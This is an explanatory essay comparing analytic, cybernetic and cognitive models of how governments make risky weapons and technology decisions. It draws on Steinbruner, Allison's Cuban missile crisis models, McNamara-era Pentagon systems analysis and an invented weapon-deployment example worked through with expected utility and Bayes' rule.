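# Models of government decision-making for risky technology and weapons choices

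## The question and the three approaches

Models of government decision-making are general accounts of how governments choose between courses of action. Political scientists use them to explain why a state built a weapon, entered a war or kept a dangerous machine in service. The models draw on economics, organisation theory and psychology. Three kinds recur in the study of weapons and other hazardous technology. Analytic models treat a decision as a comparison of expected outcomes, cybernetic models treat it as a set response to a few monitored signals, and cognitive models treat it as the product of what the decision-makers already believe. The three can give different accounts of the same decision, and they support different expectations about how bad news will affect it. The central text is John Steinbruner's *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974).

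### What makes a technology choice risky

Buying lorries is routine for a defence ministry because it knows roughly what they do and can replace bad ones. With a risky technology choice, by contrast, the outcomes are uncertain, the goals conflict, many offices share the decision, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

Officials can be uncertain about much more than the odds. *Policy Perspectives on National Security and Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Redd and Mintz, 2013) describes Steinbruner's concept of structural uncertainty as the position of someone who cannot establish the state of the environment, identify the available alternatives or assess what a chosen alternative would lead to. An official deciding whether to approve the first weapon of its kind may face all three problems, unlike a gambler at a roulette wheel, which has a known number of slots.

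Conflict among goals is a separate difficulty that even perfect foresight would not remove. A weapon that enters service early may deter an enemy sooner but also kill more of its own crews. Somebody has to judge how much safety to give up for how much deterrence (a value trade-off) or find a way to avoid that judgement. It is often unclear who this is, because the armed services, the treasury, the laboratories and the legislature may each hold part of the authority and part of the information.

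Governments can ordinarily remedy a poor decision by trying something, watching what happens and correcting course, but they can't do this when the effects are irreversible. Steinbruner used climate change as his example in his 2002 preface to a new edition of *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*. If governments wait until scientists can demonstrate particular effects with normal confidence, the process is likely to have too much momentum to deflect. If they act on a mistaken forecast, they waste effort and money and may do some harm. He added that natural selection also works by trial and correction, and that species go extinct in the process. A government has only one country, so it can hardly use that method for everything.

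### Explaining a decision and judging it

The three approaches are mainly attempts to explain decisions. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) distinguished between describing, explaining, predicting, evaluating and recommending policy. He dealt mostly with explanation, which he thought was logically prior to the rest.

Describing how officials decide is hard to keep separate from judging how they should decide, chiefly because people use the analytic approach as both a theory of what officials do and the textbook standard for what they ought to do. Redd and Mintz hold that deciding analytically should produce better decisions, though not always better outcomes. Even if they are right, it does not follow that any ministry actually decides this way. Saying that an office followed a routine is not a criticism, since the routine may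 have been the best option available. And if a government deploys an untested weapon without bad consequences, that does not show that it decided well.

### From cognitive psychology to nuclear policy

Steinbruner came to weapons policy from psychology, in which he took his first degree at Stanford. The university did not then admit its own undergraduates to its graduate programme in the subject. According to Stanford Magazine's *Foreign Policy Scholar*, he chose to leave psychology rather than study it elsewhere, and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a doctorate in political science. Kimball (2015) reports in *In Memoriam* that he finished it in 1968 and that his dissertation became the 1974 book, which takes its case material from a planned NATO nuclear force.

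On arrival he found the doctrine of deterrence, which holds that a state prevents an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. The doctrine assumes that leaders calculate consequences, but the psychology he had studied suggested that people regularly fail to do this in everyday life. In the 2002 preface he recalled his astonishment that anyone could build such policies in "apparent ignorance, or at any rate cheerful defiance" of how the mind works. He kept this worry but grew more tolerant of deterrence with time. It had the advantage that a great many people were willing to believe in it, and he thought that no coherent policy could do without ideas that people would believe in.

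Steinbruner's work centres on the distinction between calculating outcomes and adapting to feedback. A decision-maker who calculates works out what each alternative would probably lead to and chooses accordingly, while one who adapts reacts to signals from the surroundings and needs no forecast. Natural selection is the purest case of adaptation, since it produces highly refined behaviour that nobody designed. Steinbruner claimed that adaptation affects organised human behaviour a good deal more than most people admit. By 2002 he could point to computer models by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple agents produce orderly and rather human-looking patterns just by reacting to one another. One such model matched the behaviour of a historical society reasonably closely over a thousand years. These models are good evidence that adaptation can produce such patterns, but only the record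 of a particular cabinet's or ministry's decisions can show whether it works that way.

Steinbruner used nuclear alert forces to illustrate why the distinction matters. When he wrote the preface, Russia and the United States kept thousands of warheads ready to launch within minutes. If leaders on both sides calculate, the arrangement looks safe, because no leader would choose mutual destruction. He conceded that this argument is very hard to fault as far as intentions go. But if the forces mostly react to each other's signals with prepared responses in a crisis, precautions that each side regards as prudent could set off a war that neither intended.

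### The three approaches

In the analytic approach, a government compares the outcomes it expects from each alternative and chooses the best. Redd and Mintz quote a version in five steps: the decision-maker searches for relevant information, uses it to identify the alternatives, works out the likely result of each from general knowledge, judges which result best satisfies his or her wants, and acts on that judgement. The decision-maker trades goals off against each other and revises the estimates in light of new evidence. The approach's great attraction is that an outsider who knows what a government wants, what it can do and what it knows can often work out its decision without studying its internal workings. Steinbruner pressed the standing objection that real decision-makers cannot plausibly process as much information as the procedure requires.

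In the cybernetic approach, named after the study of control through feedback, the decision-maker watches a few feedback variables, tries to keep each within a tolerable range, and meets any departure with a response prepared in advance. Steinbruner called this "highly focused attention and highly programmed response", and explicitly excluded both comparing outcomes and updating probabilities. Herbert Simon laid much of the groundwork. He had argued that people and organisations have limited memory and computational power and therefore satisfice, meaning they take the first alternative that meets a minimum standard. A cybernetic decision-maker may do very well as long as the monitored variables track what matters.

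The cognitive approach starts from beliefs. Crawford (1985), in *Decision-Making in National Security Affairs*, traces the psychology of choice back to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. The mind works to keep its beliefs simple, stable and consistent, and people will reinterpret a situation to avoid this discomfort. *Rationality at the Brink* (1978), an article on failures of deterrence, gives the example of a leader in an international crisis who wants to avoid both war and the loss of prestige that would come with backing down. Any policy that serves one aim endangers the other. An analytic decision-maker would weigh the two aims, but cognitive theory suggests that, if the situation is ambiguous enough, the leader will suppress the conflict and see the crisis in a way that makes the aims appear compatible.

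By 1985 these labels were common enough that Crawford, a major in the US Army, could treat analytic, cognitive and cybernetic as the generic names of the principal models. He reported that scholars uniformly regarded the models as complementary, although nobody had yet established which circumstances called for which. Using studies of their beliefs, he classified three American secretaries of state of the early Cold War: Dean Acheson as an analytic decision-maker, John Foster Dulles as a cognitive one and James Byrnes as a cybernetic one. These examples give the models only limited support, because Crawford looked for men he could expect to fit and checked only Byrnes against the historical record. He also suggested that cognitive and cybernetic models deal mainly with how people formulate a problem and analytic models with how they solve it, in which case a single official could decide in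 more than one way within the same week.

### Allison's three models

Allison built a rival scheme around the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles under construction in Cuba and blockaded the island. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even", which Allison (1969) quoted at the start of the journal version of his paper. Allison argued that analysts use conceptual models, mostly without noticing, and that the model determines what they find.

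Most analysts use what Graham Allison called Model I, the rational policy model, later known as the rational actor model. It treats a nation as one person, with one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of the consequences. The analyst explains an act by finding the goal that makes it reasonable. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union, used this approach to explain why the Soviets put missiles in Cuba. They considered whether Moscow was only probing American intentions, and rejected this because the Soviets were installing expensive and conspicuous intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones. They kept looking until they found an objective that fitted the details.

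Model II, organisational process, replaces the nation with a set of large organisations. It treats apparent choices as the outputs of organisations following standard operating procedures, which are responses prepared in advance and triggered by a recognised situation. Analysts using the model infer that if an organisation did something today, it must already have had a procedure for doing it. Penn State's course notes, *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence of Decision discussion*, add that organisations give their leaders only a few options and that their behaviour changes only marginally from one time to the next. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, failed to camouflage the missile sites until American aircraft had already photographed them. This is baffling if we treat the Soviet Union as a single calculating state, but much less so if the crews were building the sites the way they always had.

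In Model III (bureaucratic or governmental politics), the decision results from bargaining among officials who share power but have different aims, and it may be one that none of them wanted. The analyst asks who took part, what each wanted and how much influence each had.

Allison compared explaining government decisions to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would first assume that one player was moving the pieces according to a plan to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or the pattern might suggest several players bargaining over every move. For example, black might lose a knight with no gain for the side as a whole, while the black rook becomes the chief guardian of the palace on that side of the board.

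Allison chose the Cuban Missile Crisis partly because it should have suited Model I best, with a small group of men deciding under an ultimate threat. Any insights from the other models would therefore be more suggestive. Bendor and Hammond (1992) conclude in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that the models need substantial reformulation, and Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 book does not explain the crisis.

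Allison's scheme and Steinbruner's overlap without coinciding.

| What the explanation looks for | Allison | Steinbruner |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of expected outcomes | Model I, rational actor | Analytic approach |
| Routines and prepared responses | Model II, organisational process | Cybernetic approach |
| The structure of decision-makers' beliefs | No separate model | Cognitive approach |
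| Bargaining among officials | Model III, governmental politics | No exact counterpart |

Model I and the analytic approach share a logic, although Allison's actor is a whole nation and an analytic explanation can also concern one minister. Model II and the cybernetic approach both involve routines, but Model II is a theory of organisations, while a cybernetic process can take place in one person's mind. On beliefs, Allison asks the Model III analyst to set out the players' perceptions, but he treats them as inputs to the bargaining and does not explain how the mind organises them.

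Bargaining is the main gap in Steinbruner's three approaches. He was aware of it, and Kimball describes the book as a study of how policymakers deal with the uncertainty and value conflicts that arise in bureaucratic politics. But Steinbruner treats bargaining as the setting for decisions rather than as a way of deciding. In effect, Allison asked who acts, while Steinbruner asked how whoever acts copes with uncertainty and conflicting goals. An official who bargains may calculate every move, follow the office routine or defend a conviction that no evidence will shift, so proof that officials bargained does not favour any of the three approaches over the others. Bargaining may also be a missing part of the explanation, because when two departments compromise on a figure, that figure need not follow from the way either of them thinks.

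### An invented example

A small invented case allows a direct comparison of the three approaches. A defence ministry has a new weapon and can either deploy it now or test it for two more years. At the outset, there is a 10 percent chance that the weapon has a serious flaw. Deploying now would give the armed forces the weapon two years sooner, but any serious flaw would enter service with it.

Engineers then run a diagnostic stress test, which is meant to expose hidden flaws by straining the weapon harder than ordinary use would. The weapon fails, but this does not prove that the flaw is there, since a sound weapon will sometimes fail such a test and a flawed one will sometimes pass.

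The ministry also runs routine acceptance tests, with a target pass rate of 19 in 20. The current pass rate is exactly on target. With both results available, the officials must now decide whether to deploy.

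## How the analytic approach explains a choice

An analytic explanation begins with the alternatives, which for the invented ministry are to deploy now or to delay. The analyst then needs the possible outcomes of each alternative, along with each outcome's probability and its value to the ministry. Suppose the officials would have accepted these figures before the stress test.

| Alternative | Outcome | Probability | Value |
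|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | The weapon is sound | 0.9 | 100 |
| Deploy now | The weapon has a serious flaw | 0.1 | −800 |
| Delay | No rival deploys first | 0.7 | 60 |
| Delay | A rival deploys first | 0.3 | −20 |

The values are utilities, numbers for how much a decision-maker wants each outcome, all things considered. Somebody had to weigh crew deaths against two extra years of deterrence to arrive at −800, so the table already includes that value trade-off. Stein observes in *Foreign policy decision making* that measuring goals on a common scale appears to remove the conflict between them, since the chooser only has to find the largest number. The preferences behind the numbers must also be transitive. In her example, a leader who prefers peace to all-out war, and all-out war to a low-level insurgency, must prefer peace to the insurgency.

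In this analysis, the chance that a rival deploys first is a fixed number, although in models of technology races it depends on the rival's thinking.

### Expected utility

The analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each alternative. For an alternative *a* with possible outcomes *x*:

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*x*) × u(*x*)

For the ministry, this gives:

EU(deploy) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−800) = 10

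EU(delay) = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−20) = 36

The ministry should therefore delay, even though deployment would turn out well nine times in ten. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, deploying is worth 100 − 900*p*, which exceeds 36 only when *p* is below about 7 percent. So the officials don't have to agree on an exact figure for the risk, only on whether it is above or below about 7 percent.

*Decision Analysis for Practitioners* traces the mathematical justification for using this formula through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms will choose according to the formula. Savage extended the result to people who don't know the odds. If their preferences satisfy his postulates, an observer can infer from their choices the probabilities they must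 have in mind.

### Revising after the stress test

The stress test catches 80 percent of flawed weapons and wrongly fails 10 percent of sound ones. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the original 10 percent estimate:

P(flaw | result) = P(result | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(result)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 weapons, 100 have the flaw, and 80 of those fail the test. Of the 900 sound weapons, 90 also fail. So 80 of the 170 weapons that fail have the flaw, or 47 percent. Only 20 of the 830 that pass have it, or 2.4 percent.

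The ministry's weapon failed the test, which lowers the value of deploying it to about −324, so the officials should delay. A pass would have raised the value to about 78 and justified deployment. Most weapons that fail this test are sound, but delay is still the better choice because the risk of a defect only has to exceed 7 percent to justify it.

The routine acceptance tests, with a pass rate exactly on target, matter only if a flawed weapon would have made that result less likely. If the tests don't strain the weapon enough to expose the flaw, the pass rate would be on target either way, and by Bayes' rule the risk stays at 47 percent.

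The ministry could have used the same arithmetic to value the stress test before it was run. The test had an 83 percent chance of a pass, after which the ministry would deploy, and a 17 percent chance of a failure, after which it would delay. Testing first has an expected utility of about 71, compared with 36 for delaying without a test, so the test was worth up to 35 units. A perfect test would have been worth about 58. Crawford describes analysts calculating the value of perfect information first, because if that is not worth its price, no weaker source can be. An analytic decision-maker may therefore turn down a test that is not worth its price.

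### What would count against an analytic explanation

The analytic explanation is weak if the record shows that nobody considered a trade-off. Suppose one set of papers dealt with crew safety and another with the enemy, and no official ever weighed one against the other. The ministry might still have chosen sensibly, but it did not do so by comparing outcomes as the approach describes.

The analytic explanation is also weaker if relevant evidence arrived and nobody changed their estimate. Stein says relevant information should be new, reliable, and diagnostic, meaning that it bears on how likely the consequences are. She gives the example of a report before the Iraq war that Saddam Hussein had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The report was new to President Bush and diagnostic, but it was unreliable, so an analytic decision-maker should have discounted it.

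An unchanged decision is weaker evidence than an unchanged estimate. If the stress test had raised the estimated risk of a flaw only from 10 to 20 percent, the ministry would rightly have delayed both before and after the test. Historians therefore need to find out what the officials believed at each point as well as what they did.

### Deterrence and the Pentagon's systems analysis

Deterrence doctrine applies this reasoning to the enemy, who will attack if attacking has a higher expected utility than waiting. In 1963, American officials defined "assured destruction" in these terms, as the ability, even under pessimistic assumptions, to destroy enough Soviet industry and kill enough of the population that a deliberate first strike would not be a rational Soviet policy (The President and the Bomb, *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum*, 1963).

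A government deciding whether to strike first compares the risk of striking with the risk of waiting, and people easily forget the second. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* uses this comparison to criticise "minimum deterrence", the idea that a modest but certain retaliation is enough to deter an attack. In some circumstances, the Soviets might think that waiting risked far more than the ten million deaths such a retaliation would cause, which would give them a reason to strike first even if they were sure of being hit back. On this reasoning, a government may want a large and well-protected force without being irrational or controlled by its generals.

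Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought this kind of calculation into the Pentagon's budget. *Economics of Defense* describes how the department introduced programme budgeting that year, grouping costs by purpose, such as retaliatory capability, instead of by inputs such as personnel. Officials could then compare different ways of buying the same thing. Alain Enthoven ran the office responsible for these comparisons. He had joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force, in 1956. According to his *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he moved to the Pentagon in 1960 and took charge of systems analysis the following year.

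*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* describes how McNamara tested his proposed nuclear forces. He assumed a well-executed Soviet attack on American forces in their normal peacetime state, worked out what percentage of Soviet targets the surviving forces could destroy, and compared the result with that for the larger forces the armed services had requested. Enthoven told *American Heritage* that the question of how much was enough came down to a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. If you plot targets destroyed against dollars spent, the curve eventually flattens, and more missiles add little. The same kind of reasoning counted against the B-70 bomber, which was very expensive and vulnerable in the air and on the ground.

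In 1963 the Pentagon compared forces of 950, 1,200 and more than 1,200 Minuteman missiles, which were land-based and could reach the Soviet Union, and chose 1,200. Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, objected that diminishing returns were not enough to settle the number. Another missile is still worth buying as long as it brings more benefit than it costs. Applying that rule requires putting a price on destroying one more target, which is a value trade-off that targeting data can't settle.

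The Pentagon set a required level of destruction. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* reported this level as 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million deaths) and half of industrial capacity. Gordon used McNamara's comparison of four force levels to question whether the country needed more than 950 missiles, and estimated that his proposals would save $571 million in new spending authority in the 1965 budget. A year later, McNamara (1964), in *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, used about a quarter of the population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of industry. In the text published by the National Security Archive, he conceded that the amount needed "cannot be answered precisely" and said only that the figures seemed reasonable to assume. The force ended up at 1,000 missiles, rather than 950 or 1,200, and McNamara later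 recommended keeping that number in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

These papers are good evidence that officials compared alternatives and costs, and they contain signs of revision too. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to Johnson on the Nike-X, a proposed missile defence, reported that the Soviets were deploying protected missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence forecast. The news mattered less than it might have, because the pace was still within the pessimistic case American planners had already used. McNamara treated it, along with new Soviet defences and Chinese tests, as a reason to decide the long-running question of missile defence.

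But officials can also write a comparison to justify a number they already want. A White House official suspected the Pentagon of this in 1963. In a note published by the Office of the Historian, he predicted that Enthoven would answer criticism by changing the rationale for the Pentagon's figures "without changing the figures". If his suspicion was right, the memoranda show how the Pentagon defended its numbers but tell us much less about how it reached them.

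Military critics had a different complaint, about the standard analysts used to judge value. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* notes that aircraft carried more than a million and a half tons of coal during the Berlin airlift. Flying coal made no commercial sense, but it was excellent value as a way of keeping West Berlin out of Soviet hands. The result of the analysis depends on which objective the analyst chooses, and the formula takes that objective as given.

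### Where the alternatives and probabilities come from

The formula also takes the alternatives as given. Crawford quotes James March and Herbert Simon's complaint that the theory does not explain where they come from. Suppose someone at the ministry suggests deploying a few weapons under tight restrictions, worth 70 if the weapon is sound and −50 if it is flawed. Before the stress test, this option has an expected utility of 58 and easily beats the other two. The officials could have done all their sums correctly and still missed this option. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a view from inside the profession, argues that asking good questions and inventing alternatives matter more than the calculation, but that analysts forget this because they spend most of their time calculating.

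A figure like the 10 percent is hard to justify for the first weapon of its kind, because it has no record of past failures. One school holds that there is no probability without a known frequency, so the problem is beyond analytic treatment. The other school, to which Savage belonged, treats a probability as a measure of someone's confidence, which officials can have about anything. It usually advises someone who knows nothing to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Crawford shows that the probability then depends on how the possibilities are listed. If an object at rest may either stay put or move, it has a one in two chance of staying put. If the list is stay put, move left or move right, the chance drops to one in three.

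New evidence does not necessarily reveal a possibility that the decision-maker has overlooked. Crawford imagines guessing which coin a friend has in his pocket, having left the silver dollar off the list of possible coins. When the friend reveals that the coin is not a quarter, the guesser rules out the quarter and becomes more confident about the remaining coins on the list, but is no closer to thinking of the dollar. Similarly, a ministry that applies Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the flaws its engineers have thought of, but under structural uncertainty the flaw that matters may not be one of them.

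### Ellsberg's paradox

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, found a difficulty that arises even when everyone can list all the outcomes. In the best-known version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. You choose between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning $100 if a black one is. Most people choose red. You then choose between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people choose black or yellow.

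No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black in the first bet implies that red is more likely than black. In the second bet, yellow wins either way, so preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that we cannot describe people who make both choices as maximising expected utility with any probabilities, but he did not think they were confused. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, notes that Ellsberg first put his critique to fellow decision theorists at Harvard and RAND. Several of the theorists he tried the bets on, including Savage, broke the axioms and stood by their answers.

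Later experiments often found the same pattern, but researchers dispute its strength. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between bets with known and unknown probabilities, and found that aversion to unknown probabilities was only a secondary effect.

Ellsberg proposed a rule for such cases. The decision-maker takes the expected utility on the best estimate and the lowest expected utility on any estimate that seems reasonable, and then averages the two, giving more weight to the first the more he or she trusts it:

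index = ρ × (best-estimate utility) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest utility), with ρ between 0 and 1

Suppose the ministry's best estimate of the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, but it cannot rule out 20 percent. Deploying is worth 55 at 5 percent and −80 at 20 percent. If delay is still worth 36, expected utility favours deployment, but under Ellsberg's rule the ministry will delay unless ρ is above about 0.86. Cautious officials might well behave like this with a new weapon. They would still be weighing outcomes and could revise their estimates, so I think the paradox counts more against the standard formula than against the analytic approach as a whole.

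### Inferring values from the choice

An analyst who explains a decision by what the government values needs evidence of those values from somewhere other than the decision, because some set of values would fit any choice. If the ministry had deployed before the stress test, for example, the analyst could infer that it put the harm from a flaw at less than 540, where the two alternatives break even at a 10 percent risk. That may be true, but it doesn't yet explain the decision, because the analyst could have found a figure to fit whatever the ministry did. Redd and Mintz report a real case with the same problem. New Zealand's defiance of the ANZUS defence treaty looks irrational because the country lost important allies. It looks rational once the analyst adds the money saved on defence, the security gained by promoting peace and the pressure of anti-nuclear opinion at home. Those may well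 have been the government's reasons, but the decision alone can't show that they were.

A second decision makes the inference much harder to abuse. If the ministry also deploys after the failed test, when the risk is 47 percent, the explanation holds only if the ministry put the harm from a flaw below 36. An analyst with documents showing that the ministry put the harm anywhere near 800 can no longer save the explanation by adjusting the values.

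Defenders of the approach reply that it doesn't have to describe anyone's thoughts. Redd and Mintz cite Jack Levy's point that expected utility, like its psychological rival prospect theory, is a theory of choices, not of the processes that produce them. Officials who have never multiplied a probability by a value might still choose as if they had, perhaps because experience has taught them what tends to go wrong. This defence is fair and has some support. Redd and Mintz report that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found rational choice more persuasive than two balance-of-power theories in explaining leaders' decisions in the Sino-Indian War and the Seven Weeks' War. But neither rival theory concerns routines or beliefs, so the result doesn't show that the analytic approach would explain decisions better than a cybernetic or cognitive one.

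The defence also has a drawback, because anyone who sets aside the evidence about how officials think can test the theory only against their choices. With the values in the table, the theory predicts that the ministry will deploy after a pass and delay after a failure. If the ministry would have done the same thing either way, the prediction is wrong, whatever the officials were thinking.

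## How the cybernetic approach explains a choice

A laboratory water bath has to stay between 36 and 37°C. Its thermostat turns the heater on when the water is too cool and off when it is too warm. This keeps the water at about the right temperature even when people leave doors open or lower cold flasks into the bath. The thermostat cannot detect doors or flasks, and it does not make forecasts or compare outcomes. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, used this example in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and stressed that the thermostat gets no information about a disturbance until the temperature begins to change.

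A cybernetic explanation of a ministry's choice starts with the signals that officials watch, whereas an analytic explanation starts with the alternatives.

### From the thermostat to the firm

Ashby, who was mainly interested in the brain, proposed in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables, such as its temperature, within the limits it needs to survive. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat can keep its skin at a comfortable temperature without knowing anything about combustion, by moving closer when the fire burns low and backing away when it flares up.

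Ashby built the homeostat to show how a machine could find its own response, as the cat did, rather than have its manufacturer supply one, as a thermostat does. It had four pivoted magnets that moved one another through electrical connections. The connections stayed the same while the magnets were near the centre. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees away, a switch moved to a new setting, and kept moving until the magnets settled. The switches offered 390,625 combinations of settings, with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. In a demonstration with a single magnet, he reversed a connection to make the machine unstable, and the first new setting happened to make it stable again. When he reversed the connection again, the machine went through three settings that failed before the fourth worked.

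Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot connected backwards. After a slight roll, the autopilot would keep tilting the plane further. The homeostat would do the same at first, but once the plane had tilted far enough, it would begin trying other settings. An office with one procedure and no way to look for another resembles the autopilot. Even an office that can search, like the homeostat, starts searching only after something has gone noticeably wrong.

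Herbert Simon arrived at a similar picture by studying administrators. He used the term bounded rationality for behaviour that is sensible within the limits of what people can know and work out. When administrators satisfice, the order in which they consider alternatives affects their choice. Suppose the invented ministry's officials, before the stress test, will accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 30. Delay is worth 36 and the restricted deployment 58, so they accept whichever of the two is proposed first. If that is delay, they never consider the restricted deployment.

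These officials still forecast outcomes, so their approach is only partly cybernetic. In the fully cybernetic version, as Crawford describes it, officials apply the minimum standard to feedback instead of forecasts. They try responses until one brings the signal back into its range, then keep that response.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March used this idea to explain how companies behave. In the process they called problemistic search, a problem prompts managers to go through their stock of known remedies until one produces acceptable results. The political scientist Charles Lindblom instead described officials making a series of slight changes to a single procedure. Crawford suggests that a stable organisation with a large stock of remedies can search through them, while one with few remedies has to adjust what it has. He also notes that the two accounts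 converge once an adjustment is big enough to count as a new remedy.

### The procedure step by step

Put together, these ideas give a procedure that a clerk could follow:

1. Read the current value of each feedback variable.
2. Compare each value with its tolerable range.
3. If every value is within range, carry on with the present programme.
4. If a value is out of range, apply the response prepared for that departure.
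5. Read the variable again. If it is back in range, stop.
6. If it is still out of range, try another response or a variant of the last one, and return to step 5.

A cybernetic decision-maker classes each reading only as acceptable or unacceptable. If the minimum acceptable pass rate is 19 in 20, pass rates of 18 in 20 and 10 in 20 trigger the same response, although an analytic decision-maker would draw very different conclusions from them.

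In the cybernetic approach, an organisation can still learn by keeping responses that return the signal to its acceptable range and dropping those that repeatedly fail. After twenty years, an office may have excellent procedures even if nobody there can explain why they work. When a response fails, it becomes less likely to be used next time, but nothing else need change, whereas a revised estimate under Bayes' rule can affect every decision that depends on it.

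### How a ministry divides a problem

One person following these steps could not run a weapons programme, which has far too many things to watch. Ashby proved a limit on regulation called the law of requisite variety. Suppose nine disturbances can affect a system and its regulator has three responses. If no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below three (nine divided by three). So if only one outcome is acceptable, some disturbances will lead to unacceptable ones. An office with three procedures for nine kinds of trouble faces the same limit.

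Organisations get round this by dividing the problem among more decision-makers, so that each person's task stays simple. In the invented ministry, a safety office could watch the acceptance tests, a production office the delivery date and a finance office the monthly spending. Each office has its own acceptable range and responses. If all three signals are within range, each office reports that things are in order, and no official has to judge how many crew deaths two extra years of deterrence would justify.

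The ministry still ends up with a particular balance between safety and speed. That balance results from the ranges, which different people may have set in different years for unrelated reasons. A historian would find no document in which the ministry weighed safety against speed.

### Why the ministry deploys

If deployment is already scheduled, carrying on means deploying. The acceptance tests are on target, which counts as within range. The failed stress test is not a feedback variable, so no office has a range for it or a response to it. The ministry therefore deploys as scheduled.

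The analytic approach favored delay, because the failed test made a serious flaw much more likely. The two approaches differ here on which piece of news matters. Varying the test results shows in which cases a historian could tell the approaches apart.

| Stress test | Acceptance tests | Analytic approach | Cybernetic approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | On target | Deploy | Deploy |
| Fail | On target | Delay | Deploy |
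| Pass | Below target | Deploy, unless the shortfall points to a serious flaw | Hold deliveries and apply the set response |
| Fail | Below target | Delay | Hold deliveries and apply the set response |

A decision helps distinguish between the approaches mainly when the two results conflict, because the approaches lead to much the same action when both results are good or both are bad.

The cybernetic explanation depends heavily on which programme and rules the ministry already had. If that programme had called for two more years of testing, the same procedure would have kept the ministry testing. If a rule had required a halt after any failed stress test, the ministry would have halted without anyone calculating the risk. An analyst therefore needs to use manuals, reporting forms or earlier decisions to establish what the officials were monitoring. Someone who picks the feedback variables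 after seeing the decision can make the cybernetic approach fit any decision, just as someone who picks the values afterwards can with the analytic approach.

### What to expect of technology choices

If officials follow this procedure, they should change technology in small steps. The easiest response to an unacceptable signal is to slightly change what the office already does, so each year's missile will resemble the previous one. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in defence budgets. An analytic ministry may also move in small steps when its circumstances change slowly, but it should make a large change when the evidence supports one.

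A cybernetic ministry would also react later than an analytic one, waiting until the pass rate had fallen rather than acting on a credible forecast that quality was about to fall.

The cybernetic approach predicts that programmes will persist even when a better option appears, because no step in the procedure compares a programme with other uses of the money. Bad news may not end a programme either. If the programme runs late, the prepared response may be to issue a new schedule, and if it costs too much, the response may be to buy fewer weapons. Both responses bring the signal back into range and leave the programme running.

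The cybernetic approach predicts that officials will pursue conflicting goals one at a time. Suppose the pass rate drops and the safety office halts deliveries. The delivery date slips, so the production office adds night shifts, which restore deliveries but lower the pass rate again. Under the analytic approach, the ministry would choose a combination of safety and speed and keep it until something changed. If a ministry keeps switching between the two goals while the enemy, the technology and the leadership stay the same, that is fairly strong evidence for the cybernetic approach.

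The most worrying prediction is that a danger will not affect officials' choice unless it moves a monitored signal, even if many people know about the danger. Every engineer in the invented ministry could have read the stress-test report, and the weapon would still go out on time. To refute the cybernetic explanation, a historian would look for cases in which officials changed course because of a report that no routine required them to act on.

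### Survivable errors and rare catastrophes

A regulator that reacts only to errors cannot be perfect. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains why, using a thermostat that controls the temperature of water. The thermostat detects disturbances through changes in that temperature, so if it kept the temperature completely constant, it would have nothing to react to. It can therefore prevent large errors only by reacting to small ones.

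The cybernetic approach works well when harm comes in degrees, because there is time to respond before the harm becomes severe. A land animal gets thirsty long before it would die of thirst, so it has time to find water. Similarly, a ministry buying boots can change supplier when soldiers complain about the first bad batch. The approach also works better when conditions stay much the same, since a remedy that worked last year will probably work again.

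Feedback also has to be quick. If a factory builds ten weapons a month and a defect takes two years to show, the factory will have built 240 before the first complaint, and the production office may have met all its targets by then.

This kind of control fails against rare catastrophes because there may be no small errors to learn from first. Suppose a type of weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disastrous accident. The chance of 20 years without one is about 98 percent. If the true risk is ten times higher, at 1 in 100, that chance is still about 82 percent. Twenty years without an accident therefore do little to distinguish the two risks, and in both cases the signal stays in range until the accident happens. The homeostat could safely try three useless settings because each one only moved a magnet. Nuclear forces on alert are the extreme case, since nobody could improve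 their procedures by learning from the war those procedures are meant to prevent.

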